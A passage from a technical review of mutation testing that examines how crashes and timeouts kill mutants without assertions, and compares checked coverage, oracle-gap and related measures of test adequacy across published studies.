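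More than half of AspectJ's remaining kills came from explicit checks that the deletion had missed, so its 96% makes the suite look less dependent on such checks than it is. The deletion left JUnit's `fail` method in place, along with checks inside external libraries, such as a mocking framework's `verify` method. Both raise an `AssertionError`, so they counted as explicit checks.

Programmers often use `fail` to test that a program rejects bad input. A test might call `average([])`, put `fail()` on the next line, and catch the division error. On the original program, the error skips the `fail()` line and the test passes. On a mutant that returns a number, the test reaches `fail()` and fails. Joda-Time had 1,284 tests that caught exceptions and Commons-Lang had 720, and explicit checks made up about 15% of the remaining kills in both. JTopas had seven such tests, and none of its remaining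 kills came from explicit checks. AspectJ had 37, so most of its remaining explicit checks were probably of another kind.

Excluding these explicit kills leaves about 19,300 mutants killed by implicit checks alone, or 42% of the original total. This is probably closer to what the suites would kill if they checked nothing, although some mutants the leftover checks caught might have crashed anyway.

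Deleting whole lines also caused an error in the other direction, because it removed any calls to the program inside the assertions. In Commons-Lang, implicit checks killed about 4,300 mutants before the deletion and 2,800 after it. Removing a check doesn't stop a program from crashing, so most of the mutants that were no longer killed probably survived because the tests no longer ran the code that crashed. In Jaxen, the number killed by implicit checks rose from about 2,600 to 2,900, presumably because some mutants that had failed an assertion now ran on and crashed.

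Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made the same comparison in five Java projects, using PIT.

| Project | Kills by the intact suite | Kills without assertions | Share of original kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Lang | 9,952 | 2,681 | 27% |
| JFreeChart | 11,299 | 3,789 | 34% |
| Asterisk-Java | 957 | 332 | 35% |
| lambdaj | 1,084 | 707 | 65% |
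| Urban Airship | 2,546 | 1,845 | 72% |
| All five | 25,838 | 9,354 | 36% |

The overall share is lower than Schuler and Zeller's 54%, but the range is similarly wide. Commons Lang kept about a quarter of its kills in both studies, even though the researchers used different mutation tools. This is only one project, but it suggests that the differences between projects come largely from the programs and their tests.

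### Generated tests

Tools that generate tests make this experiment easier, because they usually produce the calls first and the assertions afterwards. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023) used EvoSuite, which generates Java tests, to compare different assertions on the same calls. EvoSuite's tests killed 30,411 of 51,385 mutants. Implicit checks caught 20,597 of those killed, or 68%, without any assertions.

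The paper attributes all 30,411 kills to EvoSuite's assertions, but its other figures fit only if this total includes the implicit kills, which leaves 9,814 for the assertions. The study also tested TOGA, a neural network that writes assertions for existing calls, and reports that its assertions caught nearly 3,000 fewer mutants than EvoSuite's, or 30% fewer. This supports the lower figure, since 3,000 is about 30% of 9,814.

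Implicit kills can hide a difference between two sets of assertions. With these kills included, EvoSuite's raw score is 59% and TOGA's is about 53%. The scores look nearly equal, but TOGA's assertions caught 30% fewer mutants than EvoSuite's.

*Tratto* (2025), which presents another tool for writing assertions, disabled EvoSuite's assertions differently, by putting each one inside a try-catch block so that its failure no longer made the test fail. Any call to the program inside the assertion still runs, but if the block catches every kind of exception, it also hides crashes in that call. Adding Tratto's assertions to these suites raised the mutation score in five of six projects, by 17% in the best case and 7% on average across all six.

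### Suites with some of their assertions left

Few real suites have no assertions, so Schuler and Zeller also deleted 25%, 50% and 75% of the assertions at random. In 2011 they made one version of each suite per percentage, and chance affected the results. For example, AspectJ's mutation score was higher with half of the assertions removed than with a quarter removed. In 2013 they averaged the results of 100 random versions for each percentage.

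Schuler and Zeller found that removing 75% of the assertions lowered the mutation score by an average of 29% of its original value. Checked coverage, the share of statements whose effects reach an explicit check, fell by 36%. They concluded that checked coverage is more sensitive to missing assertions.

The falls in the 2011 version were only 14% and 23%. A different denominator may explain part of the difference in the mutation score. The 2011 score counted only mutants that the tests reached, while the 2013 paper appears to have counted all mutants, because its scores are much lower. Deleting a line that contains a call may leave some mutants unreached. Those mutants drop out of a score that counts only reached mutants, but they lower a score that counts all of them.

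Crashes only partly explain why the score did not fall further. Several assertions often catch the same mutant, so a suite can lose many of them and still kill it. In the first table, the average project lost 43% of its kills when every assertion was deleted. Deleting the first three quarters of the assertions removed 29% of the kills, and deleting the last quarter removed another 14%.

Crashes also don't fully explain why checked coverage fell further than the mutation score. The difference came from AspectJ, Jaxen and Commons-Lang, while the two measures fell at similar rates in the other four projects. AspectJ and Jaxen kept most of their kills without assertions, as one would expect if incidental kills were keeping the mutation score high, but Commons-Lang kept the fewest of all seven projects.

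Zhang and Mesbah also varied the number of assertions while keeping every test in the suite. The mutation score rose almost in a straight line as they added assertions, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight line. This correlation is the result in the paper's title, but it does not show that assertions account for nearly all of the score.

But a correlation measures how steadily the score rises as assertions are added, not how much. In Urban Airship, a client library for a messaging service, the correlation was 0.95, yet the tests achieved 72% of their kills without any of their 1,051 assertions.

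Zhang and Mesbah also compared suites whose assertions depended on similar amounts of code. The suites that ran more statements still tended to have higher raw scores, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.76. The correlations with the kills that needed assertions were only 0.01 to 0.63, and in Urban Airship none was above 0.07. Running more code gives more mutants a chance to crash, whether or not a test checks the results, so part of the link between coverage and mutation score may come from incidental kills.

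### When a crash is the only oracle

Fuzzers normally have no assertions to remove. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz and colleagues ran four fuzzers on seven C and C++ targets with 141,278 mutants. Each fuzzer first spent 48 hours on the original program, collecting inputs to cover as much of the code as possible. The researchers ran those inputs on the mutants, then gave the fuzzer another hour on the survivors, which they tested in groups to save time. They confirmed each kill by rerunning the reported input and checking that the mutant exited differently from the original.

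The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the mutants and killed 28.3% of those it reached. That comes to 8.8% of all mutants.

More time hardly helped. The researchers picked 690 mutants that the fuzzers had reached but not killed, and ran every fuzzer on each of them for 24 hours. Only three died. They then examined 100 of the survivors by hand:

- Eleven were equivalent to the original program.
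- Five might have caused a crash on the right input.
- The other 84 changed what the program did, but in ways that a crash was unlikely to reveal.

For most of these mutants, the fuzzers needed a better oracle more than better inputs. When Görz and colleagues added the memory checker AddressSanitizer, AFL++'s kill rate rose from 28.3% to 34.2% of the mutants it reached, but only from 8.8% to 9.1% of all mutants.

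The second increase is so small mainly because of guetzli, an image compressor. AFL++ reached only about half as many of guetzli's mutants with AddressSanitizer on, perhaps because the extra checks slow the program down. In the other six targets, AFL++'s kills rose 21%, from 8,795 to 10,664, although it reached almost the same number of mutants.

The fuzzers' 8.8% can't be compared directly with the Java suites' 54% because the two figures have different denominators. The 54% is a share of the mutants that the same suites had killed with their assertions in place, while the 8.8% is a share of all mutants, including the 69% that AFL++ never reached. The fuzzing experiment had no version with assertions, so nobody can calculate what share of a full suite's kills the fuzzers achieved.

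The closest common basis for comparison is the share of reached mutants that the tests killed. Schuler and Zeller reported in 2011 that the intact Java suites killed between 63% and 87% of the mutants they reached, depending on the project. Combining those percentages with the kill counts gives a rough score for the same suites without assertions.

| Tests | Share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|
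| Seven Java suites without assertions | About 42% |
| The same suites, implicit checks only | About 33% |
| EvoSuite's Java tests, implicit checks only | 40% |
| AFL++ on C and C++ | 28% |
| AFL++ with AddressSanitizer | 34% |

On this basis, tests without assertions killed between a quarter and two fifths of the mutants they reached. The results may be similar partly by chance, since the languages, mutants and inputs all differed.

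### The gap between coverage and mutation score

If tests run a lot of code but kill few of its mutants, they probably don't check the results well. *Mind the Gap* (Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the oracle gap, which is coverage minus mutation score. It suggests that developers look first at files with unusually large gaps.

One of their examples comes from Bitcoin Core, the software that runs much of the Bitcoin network. The ordinary tests for a file that verifies transactions cover 98.7% of its statements and kill 75.8% of its mutants, a gap of 23 percentage points. The project's fuzz tests cover about as much of the file but kill just under 12% of the mutants, a gap of nearly 90 points. This kill rate is far below the shares in the table above, which shows how much incidental kills can depend on the code.

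The fuzz tests killed only two mutants that the ordinary tests missed. Jain and colleagues still consider fuzzing worthwhile, because it has found subtle bugs in Bitcoin Core that ordinary tests would almost never detect.

To see whether the gap changes when checks are missing, they took 25 well-tested Java files and removed half or all of the assertions, while also varying the number of tests. They used a version of the gap that counts only mutants in covered code. The gap narrowed on average as they put assertions back, but not in every file, because some assertions also call the program and so raise coverage.

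In one file, `ShardingService.java`, the gap between coverage and mutation score was about 29 points with all 37 assertions, 32 with half of them and 41 with none. The full suite covered the whole file and killed 71% of its mutants. If coverage stayed the same, the tests still killed about 59% without those assertions. Not all of these kills were incidental, because Jain and colleagues left unchanged the tests that run several parts of the system together and the tests that check for exceptions.

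Incidental kills make the oracle gap smaller, because they raise the mutation score without any checking. Splitting the raw score into its two parts shows by how much:

> oracle gap = coverage − assertion-only score − incidental kills as a share of all mutants

Both tests of `average` cover the whole function. The call-only test has an assertion-only score of zero, so without incidental kills the gap between its coverage and its mutation score would be 100 points. It kills three of the eight mutants incidentally, which reduces the gap to 62.5 points. The asserting test has the same three incidental kills, which reduce its gap from 50 points to 12.5.

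The problem is worse in code that crashes easily. If 80% of a file's mutants crash or hang, tests that cover the whole file but check nothing have a gap of only 20 points between coverage and mutation score. Bitcoin Core's ordinary tests check a great deal but have a larger gap, so a developer who started with the largest gaps would look at the Bitcoin file first.

Large gaps between coverage and mutation score seem to be a good warning sign of missing assertions. Jain and colleagues examined 26 files with more than 80% coverage and a mutation score below 20%. At least twelve clearly lacked several assertions, and seven lacked one particular kind. The other seven were false alarms, caused by mutants in places such as log messages. But a well-covered file whose mutants usually crash would score above 20% even if its assertions were poor, so it could not have been among the 26.

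Changes in the gap for a single file are easier to interpret. Most crashing mutants crash both before and after a developer adds an assertion, so they affect both measurements about equally.

### What deleting assertions can simulate

Deleting the assertions from a mature suite simulates a developer who chose good inputs but forgot to check the results. But people usually choose inputs with a check in mind. For example, a programmer might call `average([2, 4, 6], skip=1)` because the right answer is 5, whereas code that ignored `skip` would return 4. Somebody who didn't plan to check the answer would have less reason to try a second value of `skip`.

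A suite written without assertions from the start might run less of the program and have fewer incidental kills. It might also have more incidental kills, if its author looked for inputs that crash mutants in order to raise the mutation score. The 54% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for such suites.

Random deletion also removes assertions evenly across a program, while developers probably leave them out where the right answer is hard to work out. If the missing 75% of assertions were concentrated in a few parts of the program, no others would be left there to catch the same mutants, and the mutation score might fall by more than 29%.

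Another common weakness is an assertion that checks too little, which deleting assertions can't simulate. Schuler and Zeller found an example in Commons-Lang, where a test helper converts text to a number but checks only that the result isn't null, so any number would pass. A better simulation would replace exact comparisons with weak checks like this one, but none of these experiments did so.

The original suites also had gaps. In JTopas, the tests repeatedly call a method named `next` but never check what it returns. If the seven suites had checked more, they would have killed more mutants, and the kills that remained after the assertions were deleted would have been a smaller share of the total. With 50,000 original kills instead of 45,564, for example, the 24,408 remaining kills would have been 49% instead of 54%.

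## Whether crash kills say anything about real faults

A suite can keep half of its kills without its assertions, so the mutation score is a poor measure of how well the suite checks results. But many people use the score to predict whether the suite would catch real bugs. For that purpose, a crash might count as much as a failed assertion, because real bugs also crash programs.

### The case for counting them

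For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. One, in the charting library JFreeChart, was a line that read from an array without checking that the array existed. If it doesn't exist, Java throws an exception, so a test that reaches the line in that state fails even if it asserts nothing. A bug that made the program hang would be just as easy to notice, which is why Stryker counts timeouts.

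Incidental kills are also evidence about a test's inputs. In the `average` example, the mutant that changes `i += 1` to `i = 1` loops forever on [2, 4, 6]. On a one-number list such as [5], the loop ends after one pass and the mutant returns the right answer. A call-only test therefore kills three of the eight mutants with [2, 4, 6] but only two with [5]. The extra kill reflects the fact that the longer list is the better input.

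Some tests are written to detect exceptions. Schuler and Zeller explain that the Jaxen test ignores the parser's output because its only purpose is to check that a set of paths is valid, and the parser throws an exception if one isn't.

Schuler and Zeller accept that, for detecting errors in general, it doesn't matter whether the test, the program or the run-time system detects them. Their objection concerns errors that none of the three detects. A run without crashes is evidence that a program is robust, but not that its results are correct. The run-time system catches only glaring faults, and only when the inputs trigger them, so Schuler and Zeller treat incidental kills as a measure of a test's inputs.

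*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) explains why the run-time system can't detect every fault. A program crashes when it breaks a rule that the interpreter enforces, such as the rule that an index must lie within its list. A function that picks out odd numbers when the task asked for even ones breaks no such rule, so only a check against an expected value can expose it.

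Both sides can be right about the `average` example, because the timeout on [2, 4, 6] is evidence of a better input but not that anyone checked the average. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real bugs cause crashes.

### Looking for real bugs with crashes alone

Just and colleagues' experiments include a rough test of whether crash kills are informative about real faults. They used three tools to generate tests for the fixed version of each program, then ran the tests on the buggy version. EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests that record what the program does and fail if it later does something else. JCrasher generates tests that only try to crash the program with an unexpected exception.

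| Tool | Average number of tests per suite | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 68 | 182 of 354 |
| Randoop | 6,929 | 90 of 326 |
| JCrasher | 47,928 | 2 of 350 |

JCrasher found almost none of the bugs, despite running hundreds of times as many tests as EvoSuite. This supports Schuler and Zeller, but the tools also choose different inputs, which may explain some of the difference. The bugs may also be an unusual sample, because they come from mature, well-tested programs whose developers had probably fixed most of the easy crashes before anyone filed a bug report.

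Many of the bugs would go unnoticed without an expected value to compare the result against. One, in Commons Math, divided an integer by two, and Java drops the remainder in integer division. In three dimensions, the faulty expression gives 0.159 instead of 0.063, and the program continues without crashing.

### Mutation scores and real bugs

Just and colleagues found that the raw mutation score was a fairly good guide to real bugs, which we might not expect if incidental kills were pure noise.

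They first compared 480 pairs of developer-written suites, each pair differing by a single test that exposed a real bug. Adding that test raised the mutation score in 75% of pairs. When the test also ran code that the other tests didn't, the score rose in 94% of pairs, and the test killed 28 more mutants on average. When it didn't, the score rose in 59%, and the test killed only two more.

They then compared generated suites that found a bug with those that missed it. To remove the effect of coverage, they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of the 194 bugs that allowed this comparison, the suites that found the bug still had significantly higher mutation scores.

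But Just and colleagues counted a mutant as detected if an assertion failed or the test caused an exception, and they didn't report the two separately. The correlation is therefore between real bugs and kills of all kinds.

A later study at Google has the same limitation. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) searched for coupled mutants for 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go. A mutant counted as coupled to a bug if it survived the tests that existed before the fix but was killed by the tests added with the fix. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs (about 70%), compared with 73% of the bugs studied by Just and colleagues. In both studies, many of the remaining bugs did not obviously correspond to a small code change, for example because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm.

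The definition of a coupled mutant excludes the easiest incidental kills. Google's tool creates mutants only in lines that the existing tests run. A mutant that crashes whenever its line runs would therefore be dead before the fix, so it couldn't be coupled to the bug. In the `average` example, any test that averages two or more numbers kills all three mutants that crash or hang. Those kills add the same amount to the score of every suite with such a test, so they can't help distinguish the good suites from the bad ones among them.

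Likewise, the correlation in Just and colleagues' comparison of suites on shared code must come from mutants that some suites kill and others miss. These may include crashes that need a particular input, like the endless loop that [5] fails to trigger, but neither study reports how many. So the correlation doesn't show that easy crashes predict anything, though it suggests they do little harm in comparisons of suites that run the same code, since they raise all the scores together.

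Crash kills can affect comparisons between suites that run different amounts of code, because a test that reaches new code also kills the mutants there that crash easily. This may partly explain why such tests killed 28 new mutants instead of two.

### Tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of study in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had once contained a real bug, and a suite detected the bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. The researchers measured mutation scores with PIT, which counts crashes and timeouts as kills, and they didn't separate kills by cause.

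When the models saw the fixed code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also found more bugs. The correlation across models was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was weak across different samples of tests from the same model.

Two further results suggest that the score mostly reflected how much code the tests ran. Branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests execute, predicted bug detection equally well, with the same correlation of 0.86. When Zhao and colleagues counted only mutants in code that the tests reached, the score's correlation with bug detection fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. These differences are uncertain because there were only 13 data points (two of the models ran both with and without reasoning).

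This correlation gives some support for counting incidental kills, which also depend on which code the tests run. But the models wrote ordinary unit tests, which presumably contained assertions, so tests that ran more code also checked more code. The correlation may not hold for suites that check little. A suite stripped of its assertions has nearly the same coverage as the original but would miss most bugs that don't cause a crash.

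For example, one of the bugs is in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in another type of text object, but the faulty version returns false. A test that calls the method without checking the result passes on both the faulty and the correct version.

The same bug also shows a weakness of assertions. A model given only the faulty code treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test asserting that the answer is false. That assertion would kill a mutant that always returns true, and this would count as an assertion kill even though the test requires the buggy behaviour. Implicit checks can't go wrong this way, because they don't depend on anyone's idea of the right answer.

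Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for tests written from faulty code. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass, so it would have excluded the tests that exposed the bug.

### Locating bugs with one kind of kill at a time

No published study seems to have tested whether incidental kills alone predict which test suites find real bugs, or whether an assertion-only score predicts this better than the raw score. Shi and colleagues give incidental kills no credit when they score assertions, but they didn't check their scores against real bugs.

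The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose technique locates a bug by looking for code whose mutants had earlier failed the same tests that the bug now makes fail. They suspected that a failed assertion reflects the program's intended behaviour, while an exception or timeout may be a coincidence. To test this, they trained models on one kind of kill at a time and compared them with models trained on all kills.

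They used the 357 bugs that Just and colleagues had collected. The table covers the five models that consider only the tests that fail on the faulty program. The exact-match model counts mutants that failed exactly the same tests as the bug, and the partial-match models also give credit to mutants that failed only some of those tests. The first number in each cell is how many bugs the model located by ranking a faulty method first, and the second is how many it located by ranking one in the top three.

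| Model | All kills | Assertions only | Exceptions only | Timeouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 77 / 139 | 100 / 163 | 53 / 90 | 21 / 30 |
| Partial match, scores multiplied | 82 / 151 | 108 / 185 | 60 / 97 | 23 / 35 |
| Partial match, scores added | 86 / 155 | 114 / 183 | 61 / 99 | 22 / 36 |
| Logistic regression | 90 / 152 | 118 / 181 | 66 / 109 | 40 / 79 |
| Neural network | 85 / 150 | 121 / 189 | 60 / 106 | 43 / 76 |

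Every model performed best when it used only assertion kills. Each ranked 23 to 36 more bugs in first place than it did with all kills, an improvement of 30% to 42%. Including incidental kills therefore made these models' rankings less accurate.

Exceptions might have done badly because there were fewer of them to learn from, but this probably isn't the main reason. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues kept a random tenth of the mutants, with kills of every kind. The models ranked between 60 and 77 bugs first, and each did better than with exceptions alone. Exceptions probably account for at least a tenth of kills, since in Rahman and colleagues' eleven Java libraries, 26.3% of the killed mutants were caught by exceptions alone. Timeouts are rarer, so their poor results are harder to interpret.

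The advantage of assertions mostly disappeared when the models also considered the tests that pass on the faulty program. Kim and colleagues ran six such models on 224 of the bugs. In five of them, using only assertion kills changed the number of bugs ranked first by at most four. The most accurate model, a neural network, ranked 113 first with all kills and 112 with only assertion kills. The sixth, the exact-match model, got worse, falling from 84 to 72.

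Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because the models use passing tests differently. If a test passes on the faulty program, the bug is probably not in code whose mutants make that test fail. A crash is good enough evidence because it shows that the test depends on the code. Without the crashes, the models can rule out fewer places.

An accidental timeout can even help identify a faulty method. In one earlier version of Commons Math, some mutants timed out, apparently by chance, in a method that later turned out to be faulty. Two of the models ranked that method first, though they otherwise ranked it 188th.

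The results may also depend on how the real bugs made tests fail. Kim and colleagues sorted the mutants' failures by cause, but not the bugs' failures. If most of the 357 bugs caused failed assertions, mutants that did the same would resemble them more closely. Crash kills might be more useful for locating bugs that cause crashes.

Even a clear result about locating bugs would be only indirect evidence of test quality. The technique starts after a test has failed, so the suite has already caught the bug. Suppose a bug makes a method return a null reference that crashes every test. The pattern of failures then barely helps to find the faulty method, but every test has detected the bug.

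A crash can also be easier for a person to trace than a failed assertion. *On the Limits of Execution Traces* points out that a program usually crashes close to the faulty line, while a failed assertion's error message gives the same line of the test wherever the fault is. Kim and colleagues' models used only the list of failed tests, not the error messages.

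## Checked coverage and other measures of what tests examine

Checked coverage is the share of a program's statements whose effects reach an explicit check. Schuler and Zeller designed it to find code that tests run without checking the results. It doesn't use mutants, so it avoids the question of how to count crashes.

### Tracing back from the assertions

Schuler and Zeller's tool for Java works in four steps:

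1. It finds the explicit checks, which it takes to be all calls to JUnit's assert methods in the test code.
2. It runs the tests once on the original program, recording each read and write of a variable and each jump from one part of the code to another.
3. It starts at each check and works backwards through the recording, collecting every statement that influenced the checked value.
4. It divides the number of statements collected by the number that it could have collected.

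A statement can influence a later one by writing a value that the later one reads, which is a data dependency, or by determining whether the later one runs, which is a control dependency. The statements collected in the third step form a dynamic backward slice, which is called "dynamic" because it contains only influences that arose in this run. The total in the fourth step excludes outside libraries and statements that could never be on a slice, such as a variable declaration that assigns no value.

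Schuler and Zeller's example is a method, `max()`, that returns the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`, and counts how often the program has called it. The test calls it once, with the larger number first, and asserts that the result is right.

| Statement in `max()` | Did it run? | Did it influence the checked result? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive `a` and `b` | Yes | Yes |
| Add 1 to the call counter | Yes | No |
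| Compare `a` with `b` | Yes | Yes |
| Set `maxVal` to `a` | Yes | Yes |
| Set `maxVal` to `b` | No | No |
| Return `maxVal` | Yes | Yes |

The assertion reads the returned value, and the return statement reads `maxVal`. The program set `maxVal` to `a` only because of the comparison, which read `a` and `b`. Four of the six statements are therefore on the slice, so checked coverage is 67%. Statement coverage is five out of six, or 83%. The difference is the call counter, which the test runs, but the test would still pass if the counter were wrong.

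The difference is larger for the Jaxen test that ignores what the parser returns. The test executes 83% of the parser's statements, but the parser's checked coverage is 0% because the test has no assertion to trace back from. Adding a single assertion that the result isn't null raises checked coverage to 65%.

Crashes do not raise checked coverage. The tool runs only the original program, on which the tests pass, so there are no mutants to crash. An exception in the original program does not count either, because tracing starts only at explicit checks. The call-only test of `average` therefore has a checked coverage of 0%, although it kills three of the eight mutants. The asserting test has 100%, because every statement in the function influences the average.

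A suite without explicit checks always scores zero, whereas the suites that Schuler and Zeller stripped of assertions kept 54% of their kills.

### What the tracing misses

Checked coverage can be too low because the tool misses some of the ways one statement influences another. The clearest case is XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML. Its tests cover 94% of its statements, but its checked coverage is only 28%. XStream uses a class that writes directly to memory, outside the part of Java that the tool can record. When a value passes through that memory, the tool can't connect the statement that wrote it with the one that later reads it. The same thing happens when a program writes data to a file and reads it back, or sends it over a network. The tool also can't follow values through Java's `String` class.

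Dynamic slicing also misses statements that matter because they prevent something from happening. Suppose a program sets a flag to true when all is well, and later throws an exception if the flag is false. The statement that sets the flag to true prevents the exception, but a slice contains only statements that led to something happening. Schuler and Zeller consider this problem inherent to dynamic slicing.

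Tests that provoke an exception, for example by calling `average([])`, have a similar problem. They check the program's behaviour but contain no assertion about the exception, so the statements that led to it don't count as checked. Schuler and Zeller therefore extended their tool to insert a logging call wherever a test catches an exception, and to trace back from that call too. This raised checked coverage by an average of 2.5 percentage points across the seven projects, and by more than five in XStream and Commons-Lang. A test that passes because no exception occurred, like the Jaxen test, still adds nothing to checked coverage.

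Tracing is also slow. The seven suites took between 2 and 37 seconds to run normally, but computing checked coverage took from about ten minutes to two hours. On most of the projects, that was still faster than Schuler and Zeller's mutation tool.

The practical difficulties have since grown because Java has changed faster than the slicing tools. Rahman and colleagues tried Slicer4J, a newer slicer, on their eleven libraries and got results for eight. In two of those, too few tests ran correctly for a useful comparison.

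### Dependence without detection

A more basic limitation is that a test can pass when a statement is wrong, even if the value it checks depends on that statement. If a test asserts only that the result of `average` isn't `None`, checked coverage is 100% because the result depends on every statement in the function, but the test passes whatever number the function returns.

Schuler and Zeller acknowledge that nonsensical checks can inflate checked coverage. Asserting that an object equals itself, for example, makes all the code that produced the object count as checked. They therefore recommend the measure to developers who want to improve their own tests, but advise managers against using it to evaluate the people who write tests. Mutation scores can be inflated too. Schuler and Zeller cite a course that graded students' tests by mutation score, in which some students added meaningless code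 to their programs because its mutants were easy to kill.

Rahman and colleagues give an example in which the assertions look reasonable. A method decides whether two intervals are adjacent, meaning they touch without overlapping. It first checks whether the end of either interval equals the start of the other, and then that the two don't overlap. The test tries one touching pair and one overlapping pair, and asserts the right answer for each.

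If a mutant makes the first condition always true, the overlapping pair passes that condition when it shouldn't. The second check then rejects the pair, so the method still returns the right answer and the test passes. Slicing counts the condition as checked because the answer depended on it. A third pair, with a gap between the intervals, would catch the mutant without covering any new branch. It would also catch a plausible real bug in which the code has "less than or equal" instead of "equal".

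To find out how often this happens, Rahman and colleagues compared slicing with their own measure, which counts a branch outcome as checked if forcing the opposite outcome makes a test fail. They could apply both to 8,419 outcomes in six libraries.

| Which measure counted the outcome as checked | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,049 |
| Only forcing the opposite outcome | 4,763 |
| Only slicing | 482 |
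| Neither | 1,125 |

The 482 outcomes influenced an asserted value, yet no test failed when the researchers reversed them. They make up 19% of what slicing counted as checked. In about 300 cases, reversing the outcome left the asserted value the same. In most of the others, it changed a part of an object that no assertion examined, such as the wording of an error message.

Judging by the 4,763 outcomes, slicing seems to miss far more than it wrongly credits, but many of them result from where Slicer4J starts tracing. When JUnit evaluates `assertEquals`, it may call the program's own `equals` method. Slicer4J traces back from a point before that call, so it gives the call no credit. Rahman and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 3,060 of the outcomes, nearly all in the jfreechart library. Slicer4J's incomplete record of Java's standard library accounts for roughly another 560.

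Another 734 were outcomes that tests detected only by crashing. Whether slicing should leave these out depends on what the measure is for. Rahman and colleagues intend their measure to show whether tests detect a change, and they warn against using it to judge how good the assertions are.

Their separate experiment shows why the warning matters. They switched off assertions by running each one and discarding its result, so the tests still made every call. In commons-cli, the tests cover 95.9% of branch outcomes, and 87.3% count as checked. With every assertion switched off, the share that was covered but not checked rose to 41.1%, so about 55% of all outcomes still counted as checked, presumably in most cases because the tests crashed.

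### Expected values computed by the code under test

An assertion can compare exact values and still be unable to fail, if the test gets its expected value from the code it is testing. The simplest case would be a test that compares the function with itself:

```python
expected = average([2, 4, 6])
assert average([2, 4, 6]) == expected
```

If a mutant returns 36 instead of 4, both sides become 36 and the test passes. Few programmers would write such a test deliberately, but the same flaw is hard to spot in a larger test. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found this flaw in the tests of an air traffic control simulator.

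One of those tests checked holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly while they wait. The width of the loop should be twice the aircraft's turn radius. The test required the measured width of a simulated aircraft's loop to be within 6% of the expected value, but it calculated the expected value with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the speed the simulated aircraft was flying.

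One mutant makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. The turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so it shrinks to (200/230)², or 76%, of the correct value. The loop is 24% too narrow, far more than the permitted 6%, but the test passes because the expected width shrinks by the same amount.

In general, if *m* is the measured value and *e* the expected one, the test requires

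> 0.94 ≤ *m* / *e* ≤ 1.06

A fault that multiplies both values by *k* makes the ratio *km* / *ke*, which equals *m* / *e*. Testing more inputs doesn't reveal the fault, because it cancels out on all of them.

Checked coverage gives such an assertion full credit, since the faulty code influences the value that the assertion checks. The code influences both sides of the assertion, but the slice doesn't distinguish between them. Canedo argues that the same is true of every measure in *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022), which found seven publications on measures of this type since 2007. They all measure whether code influences a checked value, regardless of where the expected value came from.

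Canedo then measured how many kills this flaw prevented. The simulator's code for holding patterns had 46 mutants. Canedo changed the source of the expected values one step at a time and reran the same mutants after each change.

| Version of the tests | Mutants killed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 26.09% |
| The test computes the turn radius itself, from published constants | 13 | 28.26% |
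| The test also sets up the aircraft's position without the simulator's function | 13 | 28.26% |
| The test also uses the published speed for the altitude, not the simulated aircraft's speed | 21 | 45.65% |

None of these steps added an assertion. The last step accounts for eight of the nine extra kills, because the expected value had depended on the simulated aircraft's speed, which the fault affected.

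However, the gain is smaller than it looks. The same three tests killed all eight of those mutants, so Canedo describes them as one symptom counted eight ways. The simulator's separate hand-written tests also already killed 35 of the 46 mutants, including all but one of the nine.

The reverse experiment reduced the number of mutants killed, as expected. Another test checked that the simulator ignores a lost signal for no more than four seconds. The test originally kept its own count of the time, and its suite killed 18 of 19 mutants. When Canedo made the test read the simulator's internal timer instead, the suite killed 14.

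Expected values of this kind aren't always harmful. Canedo found six cases in three of the simulator's twelve suites of automatically generated tests, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 kills that the repairs recovered. They do the most damage when the fault changes both sides of the assertion in proportion. If the fault affects the two sides differently, comparing a program with itself can be useful. For example, a test could assert that `average([2, 4, 6], skip=1)` equals `average([4, 6])`. This catches the mutant that changes the sign of `skip`, because the two calls then return 2.5 and 5. But it misses the mutant that starts `total` at 1, because both calls then return 5.5.

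Banning computed expected values would also be the wrong fix. Canedo's repaired test still computes the expected width, but from published constants instead of the simulator's code.

All of these measurements come from one simulator, whose author also wrote its tests and designed the study, with help from language models. We don't know how common the flaw is elsewhere. The argument that dependency-based measures can't detect the flaw follows from how those measures work, so it doesn't depend on this sample.

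The simulator also had a real bug that went unnoticed for a similar reason. When two aircraft are about to collide, the program should tell one to climb and the other to descend, but in some cases it told both to climb. The log showed opposite instructions in all 147 recorded alerts because it recorded the directions the program first chose rather than the ones it finally gave. Many mutants had survived in one part of the code, and Canedo found the bug by writing an assertion there that the aircraft must receive opposite instructions.

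### Deleting statements to see whether a test fails

A tool can delete a statement and rerun the tests instead of tracing the statement's influence. If the tests ran the statement but all still pass without it, the statement is pseudo-tested. If a test fails, the statement is required.

In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026) compared this method with dynamic slicing, as in checked coverage, and with observational slicing. They used 30 classes from six Java projects, and Slicer4J for the dynamic slicing. Observational slicing deletes lines one at a time and restores a line only if deleting it changes the tests' results. Its deletions therefore accumulate, whereas the search for pseudo-tested statements restores each statement before deleting the next.

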